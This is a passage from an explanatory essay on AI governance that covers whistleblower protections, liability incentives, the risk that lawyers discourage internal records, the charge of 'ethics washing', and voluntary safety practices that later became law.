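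Staff often know about a problem long before it appears in any report. In 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked companies not to punish people for raising concerns about risk, and to let them report anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts.

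California's law on frontier AI has required part of this since January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to someone inside the company with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law might not protect an employee who told an outside evaluator such as METR too much, because evaluators are not on its list of recipients. It also doesn't cover someone in Gebru's position, whose paper was about bias and energy use.

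Liability gives a company a financial reason to listen to its staff. In negligence cases, US courts sometimes ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a better monitoring system costs \$2 million and lowers the chance of a \$500 million accident by one percentage point. The expected saving is

$$0.01 \times \$500\text{ million} = \$5\text{ million},$$

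so a careful company should buy it. If strangers would bear the loss, though, the company saves \$2 million by doing without. Making the company pay for accidents removes that advantage.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. The state claims the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". The case has just begun, so it is too early to say what standard of care a court would apply.

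Internal records are important in legal claims about what a company could have foreseen. Red-team reports and risk assessments can prove that it took reasonable care, or that it knew about a danger and launched anyway. Lawyers may therefore advise staff to write less down, which would undermine the documentation that ethics teams have spent years promoting. Courts could reduce this problem by also treating a failure to test or keep records as carelessness. Liability is also limited in the worst cases, because a company can't fully pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns.

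### The charge of "ethics washing"

Critics call much of this work "ethics washing", meaning that companies exaggerate their concern for ethics to protect their reputations. Some insiders partly agree. One engineer told Metcalf and colleagues that the appearance of effort sometimes matters more than the results.

Ali and colleagues consider the charge of hypocrisy too simple. Their interviewees did get some products changed, though inconsistently and often without support from leadership. The researchers call this problem "decoupling", in which a company's policies, its daily practice and the results diverge. A company can therefore employ sincere people and still achieve little. The remedy would be to give those people authority and a budget, which exposing hypocrisy doesn't do by itself.

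Defenders of voluntary practice can also point out that some of it became law. Developers published model cards and safety frameworks for years before the European Union and California required similar documents. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a defence if they discover their own violations through internal review and substantially follow NIST's guidance for generative AI or a comparable framework. Lawmakers could draft such rules more easily because companies had already tried the practices and would have struggled to argue that they were impossible.

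Critics can reply that laws based on a company's practices may also copy the gaps in them. California requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks but lets them decide most of the content. A developer that weakens its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it could still drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February.
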